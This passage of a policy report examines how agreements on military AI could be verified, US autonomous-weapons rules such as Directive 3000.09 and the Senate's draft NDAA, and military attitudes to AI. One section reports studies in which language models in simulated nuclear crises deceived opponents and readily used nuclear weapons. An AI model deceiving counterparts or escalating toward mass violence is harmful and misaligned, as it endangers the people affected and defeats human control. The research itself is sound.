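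AI is in what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" of technologies that are widely used and whose military versions are hard to tell apart from civilian ones. In their study of 24 technologies, states failed to reach agreements on almost every one in that zone, including modern drones, cyber weapons and space systems. States also badly wanted many of these technologies, so it is hard to know how much inspection problems contributed to the failures.

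Coe and Vaynman list three things that could help: a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying, better remote sensors, and more open societies. Iraq's experience suggests that a neutral inspectorate works only if nobody can use it for spying. Researchers are also working on software that could check a program and reveal only whether it passed, roughly as the factory sensor did for missiles.

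### How likely detection has to be

Checks don't need to be perfect to deter cheating. In the earlier example of two rival states, each gets 3 if neither builds, 4 if it builds alone, and 1 if both build. Suppose they agree not to build, and state A considers cheating. A gets 4 if B doesn't notice, but 1 if B does, because B then builds too.

If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth 4(1 − *d*) + *d* on average, or 4 − 3*d*. Restraint is worth 3, so it is the better choice when *d* is above one third. If the secret weapon would be worth 10 instead of 4, cheating is worth 10 − 9*d*, and restraint is better only when *d* is above seven ninths, or about 78%. If cheating is worth less than 3 even when undetected, restraint is better without any checks.

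This helps explain why so many agreements have no system for checking compliance. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 40% of 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 had no oversight. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) notes that states regularly respect the ban on expanding bullets, even though it has no compliance measures. But armies can easily do without such bullets, as they can without blinding lasers. States wanted independent checks when the stakes were higher, but they have largely stopped agreeing to them. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with such checks in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

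By the same calculation, modest limits should be easier to keep than total bans. Coe and Vaynman give the example of nuclear weapons. A few secret warheads matter much less if each side may keep a hundred than if neither may have any, so the higher limit needs less checking. Likewise, a treaty that let armies keep most of their autonomous weapons should need less checking than one that banned them all, because a cheater would gain less.

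But the calculation leaves out several things, including false alarms. Suppose there is a 10% chance that B wrongly accuses A of cheating and starts to build, leaving both with 1. Restraint is then worth 2.8 on average instead of 3, and *d* must be above 40% instead of 33%. False alarms seem likely with autonomous weapons, because a fast human operator and a program may behave alike.

It also assumes that inspections do no harm to the side being inspected. If inspectors learned enough about A's forces to reduce A's payoff by 2.5, restraint would be worth only 0.5 to A. A would get 1 if there were no agreement and both sides built, so it would refuse to sign however good the inspections were.

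Detection must also come before A has used the weapon to win a war, or it will be too late to reduce A's gain. B must then be willing to respond, which may depend on whether it can convince its own government and allies without exposing its spies. A acts on its own estimate of *d*, so a government that is too confident about keeping a secret may cheat even when good checks exist. Soviet leaders presumably expected to hide their biological weapons programme, and for years they largely did.

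### Checking chips and data centres

Most research on checking AI agreements concerns the large data centres that train and run frontier AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to find AI chips, to show that their owners aren't using them for banned training, and to test the resulting models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups the methods into six "layers", each of which could give separate evidence of compliance. The layers are the last six rows of the table below. The last column is a judgement about how an army would probably react.

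| Method | How it works | Readiness | In a classified military facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and site visits | Inspectors count the chips and install cameras to see that none leave | Usable now | Possible if the chips are in a separate building |
| Features built into chips | The chip keeps a record of its work | Some exist, but not secure enough against a hostile state | Unlikely, since an army would fear foreign access to its chips |
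| Network monitoring | Devices record data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research | Unlikely, since the data may be secret |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use and compare it with the declared work | Needs research | Perhaps, since meters reveal less than the data does |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Usable now | Possible, but staff could face prison |
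| Staff interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable now | Unlikely, since staff know other secrets |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies, intercepts and satellites | In use | Yes, since it needs no permission |

Site visits are the simplest way to start checking compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them "currently deployable", but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors could do some of the work by video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote tours in which an auditor tells staff where to point the camera. The United States could use these tours to enforce its own export controls, and they might later help with an international agreement.

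Chips could also report their location. A server in a known place sends a signal, and the chip replies. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its signal, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Scher and Thiergart like this method because it needs no visits and may reveal only a rough location. But it depends on a secret key inside each chip, and they think chips probably need better protection against tampering first.

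Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to find out what they are used for. Scher and Thiergart propose that data centre owners account for their chips' time. The owner declares each job, inspectors confirm as many as they can, and the owner then shows that the remaining chip time is not enough for a banned training run.

The accounts of chip time would have to be very accurate. A training run at the upper limit in the MIRI group's draft takes sixteen H100 chips about two years, or roughly 280,000 hours of chip time. A data centre with 10,000 such chips provides 7.2 million hours in a 30-day month. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 96% of that month's chip time to rule out a banned run. For a centre with 100,000 chips, the figure is 99.6%. Unexplained time also adds up from month to month, so the real standard would be stricter.

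Nobody can meet that standard yet against an uncooperative state. One way to check a computing job is to rerun part of it in a data centre that both sides trust, but they would have to build one first. Other methods rely only on outward signs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip draws. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) examines the link between a data centre and the outside world instead of individual chips. This research has reached real hardware, but testing a laboratory's own chip is much easier than monitoring thousands of a rival's chips.

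Methods that rely on people are ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective, but Baker and colleagues are more cautious because the result depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Past cases support this caution. For example, investigators discovered much of Iraq's biological weapons programme only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

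Several weak methods together can still deter cheating. If each of the six layers had a 20% chance of catching a violation, and the chances were independent, at least one would catch it 74% of the time. That is well above the one third needed in the first version of the example, but just below the 78% needed in the second. The chances wouldn't be fully independent, though, because a small and loyal staff would make both interviews and whistleblowing less likely to work.

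*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI agreements would be no worse than those that states managed with nuclear weapons. These preparations include private and affordable ways to inspect chips, and a first, incomplete system that governments could quickly extend. This is plausible for commercial data centres, but the preparations are unfinished. Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they survey need years of research, although more access for inspectors can often make up for missing technology. If the United States and China signed an agreement tomorrow, they would have to rely mainly on visits, informants and spies.

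Inspectors would probably get less access to military sites than to civilian ones. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let inspectors monitor reactors and centrifuge plants closely, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman think Iran could not safely have accepted closer monitoring, because inspectors at the bases might have learned what to bomb. Under an AI agreement, inspectors might similarly be able to watch a company train a model in a commercial data centre, but lose sight of it once an army copied it onto its own secure computers.

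None of these methods would help much with drones. Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, and drone software needs far less computing power.

### Checking weapons after they are used

Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way round the problem of software updates in 2013. Instead of asking what a weapon could do, inspectors would ask whether a person had controlled the attacks it carried out. Altmann's 2024 article sets out the method in more detail:

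1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands she gave and her hands on the controls, along with her identity and her commander's. The weapon records when it fired.
2. A computer turns each record into a "hash", a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record. A sealed device stores the hash and the time.
3. An international body collects the hashes, which reveal nothing about the attack. The army keeps the records.
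4. Months later, the body asks for the records of certain attacks, chosen at random or because they look suspicious. It computes the hashes again and checks that they match.

This is a good way to reconcile transparency with security, because the army hands over its secrets only when they no longer matter in the fighting. The method would probably miss a single violation but detect repeated ones. If the international body checked a random 5% of attacks and every attack left a record, an army that made eight unlawful attacks would have about a 34% chance of being caught, and one that made thirty would have about a 79% chance.

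Whether checking records would work for the drone that hunts air-defence vehicles depends on the rule. Altmann wants a person to control every attack, so a drone that attacked with its radio silent would break the treaty. The ICRC's proposal would allow such a drone within limits. The records would then have to show what limits the planners entered before launch, such as the stretch of road, the class of vehicle and the two-hour limit, and whether the drone stayed within them. But a drone that explodes on its target destroys its own record. Altmann proposes sending the data back just before the attack, which would fail if jamming had cut the link.

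The number and low price of small drones are another difficulty. Altmann says the equipment would cost very little compared with the weapon, which is true of a large military drone. But the 4.5 million small drones that Ukraine planned to buy in 2025 cost less than $600 each on average. An inspectorate would struggle to register millions of weapons that may last only one flight, let alone inspect them.

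The records also could not prove that someone thought about an image before pressing a key, although they could usefully show how long she looked at it. Similar logs might be more valuable for decision-support systems, although Altmann didn't design his method for them. A targeting system's computers can record when an officer opened a file, which warnings appeared and how soon he approved the strike. After Minab, such a log could have helped settle whether staff ignored warnings about old intelligence or never received any.

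Gubrud and Altmann argued that an army would have to test a powerful autonomous weapon extensively and could hardly hide tests on that scale. Inspectors could ask for the test records, although these contain the weaknesses that an army most wants to keep secret. Altmann also suggests letting inspectors observe exercises, as European states have done with conventional forces. The argument that tests are hard to hide was probably more reassuring in 2013 than it is now, because drone makers in Ukraine can try out new software in combat, where a test looks like any other attack.

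Some violations might be visible on the battlefield. Altmann mentions weapons that react faster than a person could, and a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could plausibly direct. Such signs justify an investigation but don't prove a violation, especially since most proposals would allow automatic defences that react just as fast.

Vaynman and Volpe also favour rules on behaviour over rules on capabilities when a technology is as hard to inspect as AI. They accept that under such rules states can respond only after the damage is done. An investigation also needs the accused army's cooperation. A treaty could give states a reason to cooperate by treating a refusal to hand over records as a violation in itself, but a government may still refuse for other reasons, as Iraq did.

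Altmann considers political will the main obstacle, and recent events support his view. Governments dropped traceability from the UN experts' text in September 2026. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published even its own report on Minab, and an international inspectorate would ask for more than that, including the underlying records.

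## Whether national rules bind a country's own forces

A country can check its own army far more easily than a rival's. An American auditor with a security clearance can read a drone's code and study its failures in tests without revealing to Russia how to jam it. But a government usually writes the rules for its own forces, judges whether they have obeyed, and can change the rules when they restrict what it wants to do.

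The United States is the best country for studying this question because it publishes its main rule, Directive 3000.09, and Congress is trying to turn much of it into law.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Engineers must test the weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who tries to fool the weapons. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for instructions. Operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off, and lawyers must review the weapon.

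Many autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must give the first approval, and they examine the design, the testing plans and a preliminary legal review. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials check whether the tests confirmed the design and whether the operators' training is ready.

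Whether the drone that hunts air-defence vehicles needs this review depends on how its designers let people use it:

- If a person must choose each vehicle, the drone is semi-autonomous and exempt. But it must not pick new targets for itself when it loses its radio link.
- If the drone picks vehicles and an operator can only cancel the attack, it needs review, because it is attacking. An operator-supervised weapon that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship or base is exempt.
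- If the drone searches with its radio silent, it needs review.

The 2023 version extended the exemption for supervised defences to those that protect uncrewed vehicles. It also exempts autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming. The deputy defence secretary can waive senior review when there is an "urgent military need", but cannot waive the legal review.

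The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, or software that only recommends targets to people. The Pentagon could therefore have fully complied with it and still used Maven as it did in Iran.

### How often review has stopped a weapon

Nobody outside the government can say how often senior review has taken place. In November 2023 a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. There is no public record of the reviewers rejecting a weapon, or of a waiver.

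This silence has several possible explanations. The armed services may have proposed few such weapons, or they may have added a human approval step to avoid the review, in which case the directive would have changed designs without any proposal being refused. Gregory Allen, by then at CSIS, reported in 2022 that many people in the Pentagon wrongly believed the directive banned autonomous weapons. For some years, that belief may have restrained engineers more than the directive itself did.

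Congress gets more information than the public does. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive. The act for 2025 requires regular reports until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed, and the act for 2026 requires notice of waivers. These duties are useful because they are statutory and a defence secretary can't cancel them, but they only require the Pentagon to report its actions to Congress, without restricting them.

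### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also directs agencies to drop suppliers that repeatedly limit how the government uses their AI.

The update doesn't appear to have been published by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without announcing it. If it issued the update, the defence committees should already know, because of the 30-day rule.

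NSPM-11 gives only a few clues about what the new directive might contain. It says the directive must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. Its general policy is to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while making sure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action as needed. An officer could meet that definition by grounding a type of drone after it had hit the wrong vehicle. The memorandum never mentions "human judgment", the phrase at the centre of the current directive, although it criticises America's competitors for using AI with little regard for human oversight.

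A law-firm analysis on Mondaq says that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum supports constitutional rights only in words. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for a milder revision that would update the directive's terms and keep its basic structure. NSPM-11 does not rule this out.

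The administration has already sped up reviews for weapons that defend against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an instruction that Hegseth signed on 28 September. Under it, lawyers should complete their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Officials who reject a request to use such a weapon must sign an explanation, and commanders must weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon. These rules are sensible for a base under attack from drones, and the Pentagon says they don't change the rules on using the weapons. But an official who must explain every refusal has a reason to approve doubtful cases. If the new Directive 3000.09 copied this approach for attack drones, the Pentagon could still require senior review but make it much weaker.

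### What the Senate committee wants to make law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act on 10 June, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11. Its section on military AI largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The table compares the section with the 2023 directive, using the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

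| Subject | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same, and people must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" |
| Supervision and shut-off | Operators have clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Operators can supervise the system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control through a fail-safe |
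| Records | Staff must be able to audit the system's methods and data | The system keeps records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Testing | Realistic tests and senior review | The same review becomes law, with set criteria for testing |
| Failures | No shared register | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | No specific rule | AI may not decide to launch or detonate one |

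The text would make the Pentagon's independent testing office responsible for showing that these systems work against an enemy who adapts. The administration wants to cut that office's budget.

The supervision rule could have the largest effect on weapons, but its wording doesn't settle whether a drone may fly with its radio silent. If "allow for supervision" means that the drone must carry a radio, the army can comply and then switch the radio off. If it means that an operator must always be able to step in, the rule would ban radio-silent flight, the mode armies want most when the enemy is jamming. The ICRC's proposal deals with this by requiring supervision only where feasible. Under the Senate text, Pentagon lawyers would probably decide first, and they would have good reason to choose the weaker reading.

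The rule on records is clearer and would restore the traceability requirement that the UN experts dropped in September. Even when a drone destroys itself, the army could keep the software version, the target library and the limits planners entered, though perhaps not the last images from its camera. The rule would matter more if it also covered decision-support software such as Maven.

The repository might be the most useful part. A unit whose drone nearly attacks an ambulance may treat it as a local fault, while an analyst who can read forty such reports would see that the software misreads a certain shape of vehicle in snow. But this works only if units report near misses that nobody else noticed, and they may not if they expect blame.

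The text restrains armed forces less than this list suggests, because it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the same technologies. Elsewhere the committee proposes a separate command for robotic and autonomous systems.

### AI and the decision to use nuclear weapons

In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but it did not attach a ban. The October 2024 framework accompanying President Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 went further, forbidding agencies to remove people from actions critical to informing or carrying out such a decision.

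NSPM-11 rescinds that memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The administration may have restored the rule in guidance that NSPM-11 orders, some of it in a classified annex. There is no sign that the administration wants to automate a nuclear launch, and Trump's reported understanding with Xi in November suggests that it does not. But a written American rule on the gravest use of military AI seems to have lapsed because a new president replaced his predecessor's memorandum.

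The Senate text would forbid AI from making any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had tried to pass a similar ban in 2023. The Senate ban should be the easiest of the limits to keep, because it protects the president's own authority. It is also narrower than Biden's framework, which covered information as well as the decision. The Arms Control Association notes that the Senate committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's 2 June proposal to ban the use of AI for nuclear targeting. An AI system could therefore choose targets for a nuclear strike, as long as a person gave the order.

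### Where the legislation stands

None of this was law in early December 2026. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, gives the vote as 216 to 212, while the trade publication MeriTalk gives it as 219 to 206. Most Democrats voted against it because of the war with Iran. A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on their chamber's version, largely for the same reason, although it contained the AI rules written by two of their leaders.

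The main AI provision MeriTalk reports from the House bill is a programme for tracking incidents and vulnerabilities in every kind of AI across the Pentagon, from development and testing to use in the field. It would record failures, but it doesn't set rules for supervising weapons or shutting them off. Both chambers want some way to collect reports of AI failures, so that idea has the best chance of surviving if negotiators drop whatever is contentious. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged Congress to include robust limits in the final act.

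By late November the leaders of the two armed services committees were working on a joint version of the bill, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. In Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine says he expects the bill and the defence budget to "get resolved at the same time", which would tie the AI rules to a dispute over hundreds of billions of dollars. Trump had said in the summer that he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him a voting bill that was stuck in the Senate.

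Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers by wide margins, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the future of the defence bill uncertain. Delay might not hurt the AI rules much, since Democrats wrote most of them. But Trump could veto a stricter version, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

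### Whether a statute would hold better than a directive

Presidents can easily change weapons policy when only the executive controls it. President Obama restricted American use of anti-personnel mines in 2014, Trump lifted the restrictions in 2020, and Biden restored them in 2022. Companies and officers who expect such reversals have less reason to design weapons around the current rule.

A statute is harder to reverse, but presidents can often get around it. For years, American law has barred the transfer of cluster munitions that leave more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. Biden sent such weapons to Ukraine in 2023 under a separate law that lets a president override limits on military aid. A president can also claim that a rule intrudes on his powers as commander-in-chief. When Congress banned cruel treatment of detainees in 2005, President George W. Bush signed the law but said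 he would interpret it in line with those powers. The Senate text's effect will therefore depend on which exceptions Congress leaves in it and how closely Congress monitors its use afterwards.

The Autonomous Warfare Command shows how much the executive can do before Congress acts. Vincent says creating it requires legislation, but according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president may create a combatant command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. The Senate would still have to confirm its commander, and the special powers to buy equipment may need a new law. Support in Congress for the command looked weak in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The team behind it already coordinates spending and testing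 on autonomous systems, so a refusal by Congress would slow this work but not end it.

Courts are unlikely to enforce either kind of rule for the people an autonomous weapon harms. NSPM-11 states that it gives nobody a right to sue the government. A statute could create such a right, but American judges have repeatedly refused to examine military targeting. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998. In 2017 the same court dismissed a suit by relatives of two men killed in a drone strike in Yemen. In both cases, the judges treated the choice of target as a political question that courts cannot decide. A court would probably also dismiss a suit by a family whose relatives died because an officer skipped the tests that the Senate text requires.

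Congress therefore has to enforce its own rules. It can withhold funds, and officials who spend them anyway may be breaking the law. Senators can hold up a commander's confirmation. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) finds that the Senate's bill restricts travel for some officials until they meet set objectives, a penalty that is small but that senior people notice. The new Democratic majorities have promised close oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts.

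A legislature can use these powers only if it knows what is happening. This supports the records and the incident repository more than it supports the broader language about human responsibility. If the Pentagon claims to meet a legal requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a senator can do little to challenge it without evidence, such as records showing that officers spent four seconds approving each target.

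A statute may also commit the country to a standard before anyone understands the technology, and Congress could take years to correct a bad rule. This is a fair objection to fixing technical details in law, but not to requiring duties such as keeping records, reporting failures and leaving nuclear launch to people, which should remain sensible however well the software works. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, suggests a compromise in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He wants Congress to write the revised weapons rules into law once the Pentagon has issued them. That would protect the rules from the next president, even if the revision weakens human control.

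### Britain, the Netherlands, China and the European Union

Britain relies on policy, much as the United States does. In 2022 its defence ministry said it opposed AI weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life. A rule book it published in 2024 requires the main parts of the armed forces and ministry to name senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI. Ministers can change both the policy and the rule book without a vote in Parliament. Britain belongs to Additional Protocol I, so it must also review the legality of new weapons, but it doesn't publish the results. In 2023 a House of Lords committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, partly so that it could make meaningful policy about them, but the government declined.

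European courts have been more willing than American ones to examine what armies do. In 2013 Britain's Supreme Court let the families of soldiers killed in Iraq sue the defence ministry over their equipment and training. In 2022 a Dutch court went further and held the Netherlands liable for bombing a walled compound in Afghanistan in 2007, because the government had not shown that it had enough information to treat the compound as a military target. An army that had to meet that standard for a target suggested by software would need to keep the kind of records the Senate text requires. But the ruling came 15 years after the attack, too late to restrain anyone during a war.

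China has published far less. At talks in Geneva it supports human control of weapons, and as a party to Additional Protocol I it has the same duty as Britain to review new weapons. It doesn't appear to have published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public, and its data security law leaves military data to the Central Military Commission, the body under Xi Jinping that commands the armed forces and makes their regulations. The armed forces may well have strict internal rules, since commanders everywhere dislike weapons they can't control. But neither courts nor an opposition party can check whether the forces follow these rules, and foreign governments can't rely on rules they have never seen.

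The European Union has the most detailed AI law of any large jurisdiction, but its AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Lawmakers argued that defence remains largely a matter for member states and that international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to an army and a police force, the Act covers the police version. The EU's defence fund may not pay for lethal autonomous weapons that attack people without meaningful human control over target selection and engagement, with an exception for some defensive systems. Member states can still develop such weapons with their own money.

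### Whether the rules make autonomous weapons acceptable

Some opponents of autonomous weapons suspect that national rules do more to approve these weapons than to limit them. The directive gives the armed services a lawful way to build one, which officials can cite when anyone objects. Seven months after the Pentagon revised the directive, its deputy secretary announced a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. In Geneva, the United States has presented the directive as an example of how states can apply existing law, which also helps it argue that a treaty is unnecessary. The Senate text also fits this suspicion, because it combines limits with a call to use the technology as widely as possible.

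But this evidence doesn't show that there would be fewer autonomous weapons without the rules. The Pentagon's programme was a response to China, and the armed services are unlikely to have abandoned autonomy just because they had no review procedure. They could have built the same weapons with less testing. The suspicion is more convincing when applied to diplomacy, because a government with a respectable national policy can refuse a treaty with less political damage.

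This criticism applies to some rules more than others. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons doesn't approve any weapon. A requirement that weapons include a way to stop them changes what engineers build, regardless of who later cites it. Senior review is the rule most open to the criticism, because its effect depends entirely on whether the reviewers ever refuse anything. The Pentagon could answer much of the criticism, without helping an enemy defeat its weapons, by publishing how many weapons it has reviewed, how many it changed or rejected, and how many waivers it has granted.

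## Why military awareness of risk may not become policy

A senior official can refuse a bad weapon only if someone tells her what is wrong with it. The soldiers and engineers who see AI systems fail usually know first. If their knowledge shaped policy, a government might restrain its own programmes without a treaty or a new law. The best public evidence on this comes from the United States, where officers are fairly open about their doubts, but their warnings can stall at several points before they can change a decision.

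### What officers think of AI

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the armed forces will draw future generals and admirals. In October 2023, Lushenko asked them to imagine a large war against an equally powerful enemy. Each officer rated their trust in nine versions of a new AI system, whose features Lushenko varied at random. On the scale below, 0 means strong distrust, 0.5 is neutral and 1 means strong trust.

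| Feature of the system | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Person and machine share control | 0.68 |
| Lowest precision tested | 0.59 |
| Highest precision tested | 0.70 |
| Under international regulation | 0.67 |
| Causes the most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

The officers trusted full autonomy less than shared control but still rated it slightly above neutral, so they were wary of it but not opposed. Using it for strikes lowered their trust further. The sample was also small. Lushenko, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute about what appears to be the same survey, reports nearly 100 usable responses and says they don't represent the armed forces as a whole.

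Officers may also support a weapon they don't trust. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, calls this a serious problem. Distrust in a survey therefore doesn't predict that officers will object.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested how future officers behave rather than asking for their views. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The cadets changed their answers about half as often as 702 young civilians who had taken the same test in 2022. They were nearly twice as likely to change when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when told testing was still under way. Whether the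 adviser was described as an AI or a human made little difference.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain these results. But the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice pictures right against 52% for the civilians, so they had less reason to change their minds. Because the researchers chose at random which advice would be correct, an adviser described as thoroughly tested was no more likely to be right. Outside the experiment, trusting an adviser because of that description makes sense only if someone has done the testing.

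### Commanders' warnings and simulated crises

Some commanders have expressed doubts in public. In May 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, called for a "reality check" on AI at a conference in Florida. He said that very few systems on today's battlefields, if any, run "true AI" on the weapon itself (Breaking Defense, 2026). He can imagine AI choosing targets, but according to AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution*, he insists that people must first be confident about where it will deliver violence.

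However, Bradley wasn't asking the Pentagon to slow down. According to Small Wars Journal's *SOF at the Edge* (2026), he had told senators a month earlier that sustained investment in research, including AI, was critical to his forces.

Researchers have found other reasons for caution by testing language models in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of imaginary countries during nuclear crises lasting more than 300 turns in all. The models reasoned about their opponents and deceived them, and all three readily used nuclear weapons. A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that changes to the scenario significantly affected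 the models' answers.

Payne ran his simulations only in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests whether the cultural associations of another language can make models more restrained, and its subtitle recommends asking in Japanese. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such tests to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

These studies are weak evidence about what would happen in a real crisis, because starting a nuclear war in a game has no real consequences and a president would also hear from people. They also don't show how officers would treat a model's advice. But if the wording or language of a question can change the answer, a staff officer can't know whether asking differently would have produced different advice. That is a good reason not to rely on these models for such decisions, even if they are less likely to escalate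 than the simulations suggest.

### The office that tests weapons

If a drone that hunts air-defence vehicles keeps mistaking snow-covered buses for rocket launchers, an operator might report it. To change policy, her warning would have to reach people who can confirm the fault, then the officials who approve weapons, and finally the politicians who set policy. No public record traces a real warning about an AI weapon through all these steps, so the route is an inference, although there is evidence about each step.

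The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation should be able to determine whether a fault lies in one drone or in the whole design. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons that didn't work. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who now teaches engineering, calls the office the last hurdle before a technology reaches the field, according to *Auf die Hälfte reduziert* in the German magazine t3n.

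In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 civilian posts to 30. He said some of its work was redundant and that it slowed weapons delivery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. The office was back up to 45 posts by January 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the office oversaw 173 weapons programmes in 2025, down from 265 the year before. Some of the programmes no longer overseen had finished testing or ended, so the staff cuts don't explain the whole fall.

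New weapons may be the most likely to escape the office's attention. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster route for developing weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Defense News, which also ran the article, adds that the office closed the unit responsible for strategy, policy and emerging technologies. It also lost deputy directors who ranked roughly level with two-star generals. A junior tester can still warn a general that a drone attacks the wrong targets, but the general can presumably ignore her more easily than he could a deputy director.

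The administration then also proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. It requested $112.4 million for the financial year that began in October 2026, down from the $336.1 million Congress had approved for the previous year, according to *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Pentagon). Over the same period, planned spending on all research, development and testing would rise from about $210 billion to $344 billion, so the office's share would fall from $1.60 in every $1,000 to 33 cents. The armed services also test weapons, but their tests are less independent because they want to buy the weapons.

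Congress can refuse the cut, and it has protected the office before. The 2025 reorganisation reduced the office's budget by almost 80%, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), but the Pentagon's table shows that Congress approved only about 4% less for 2026 than the office received in 2025. The office still lost most of its experienced staff, and money can't replace them quickly.

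Nobody has publicly shown that these cuts let a faulty weapon reach troops. t3n quotes Mark Cancian, a former Pentagon official now at CSIS, as saying that they wouldn't suddenly make weapons ineffective, but that testers might miss some faults, which would then appear in combat.

### Who hears about the faults

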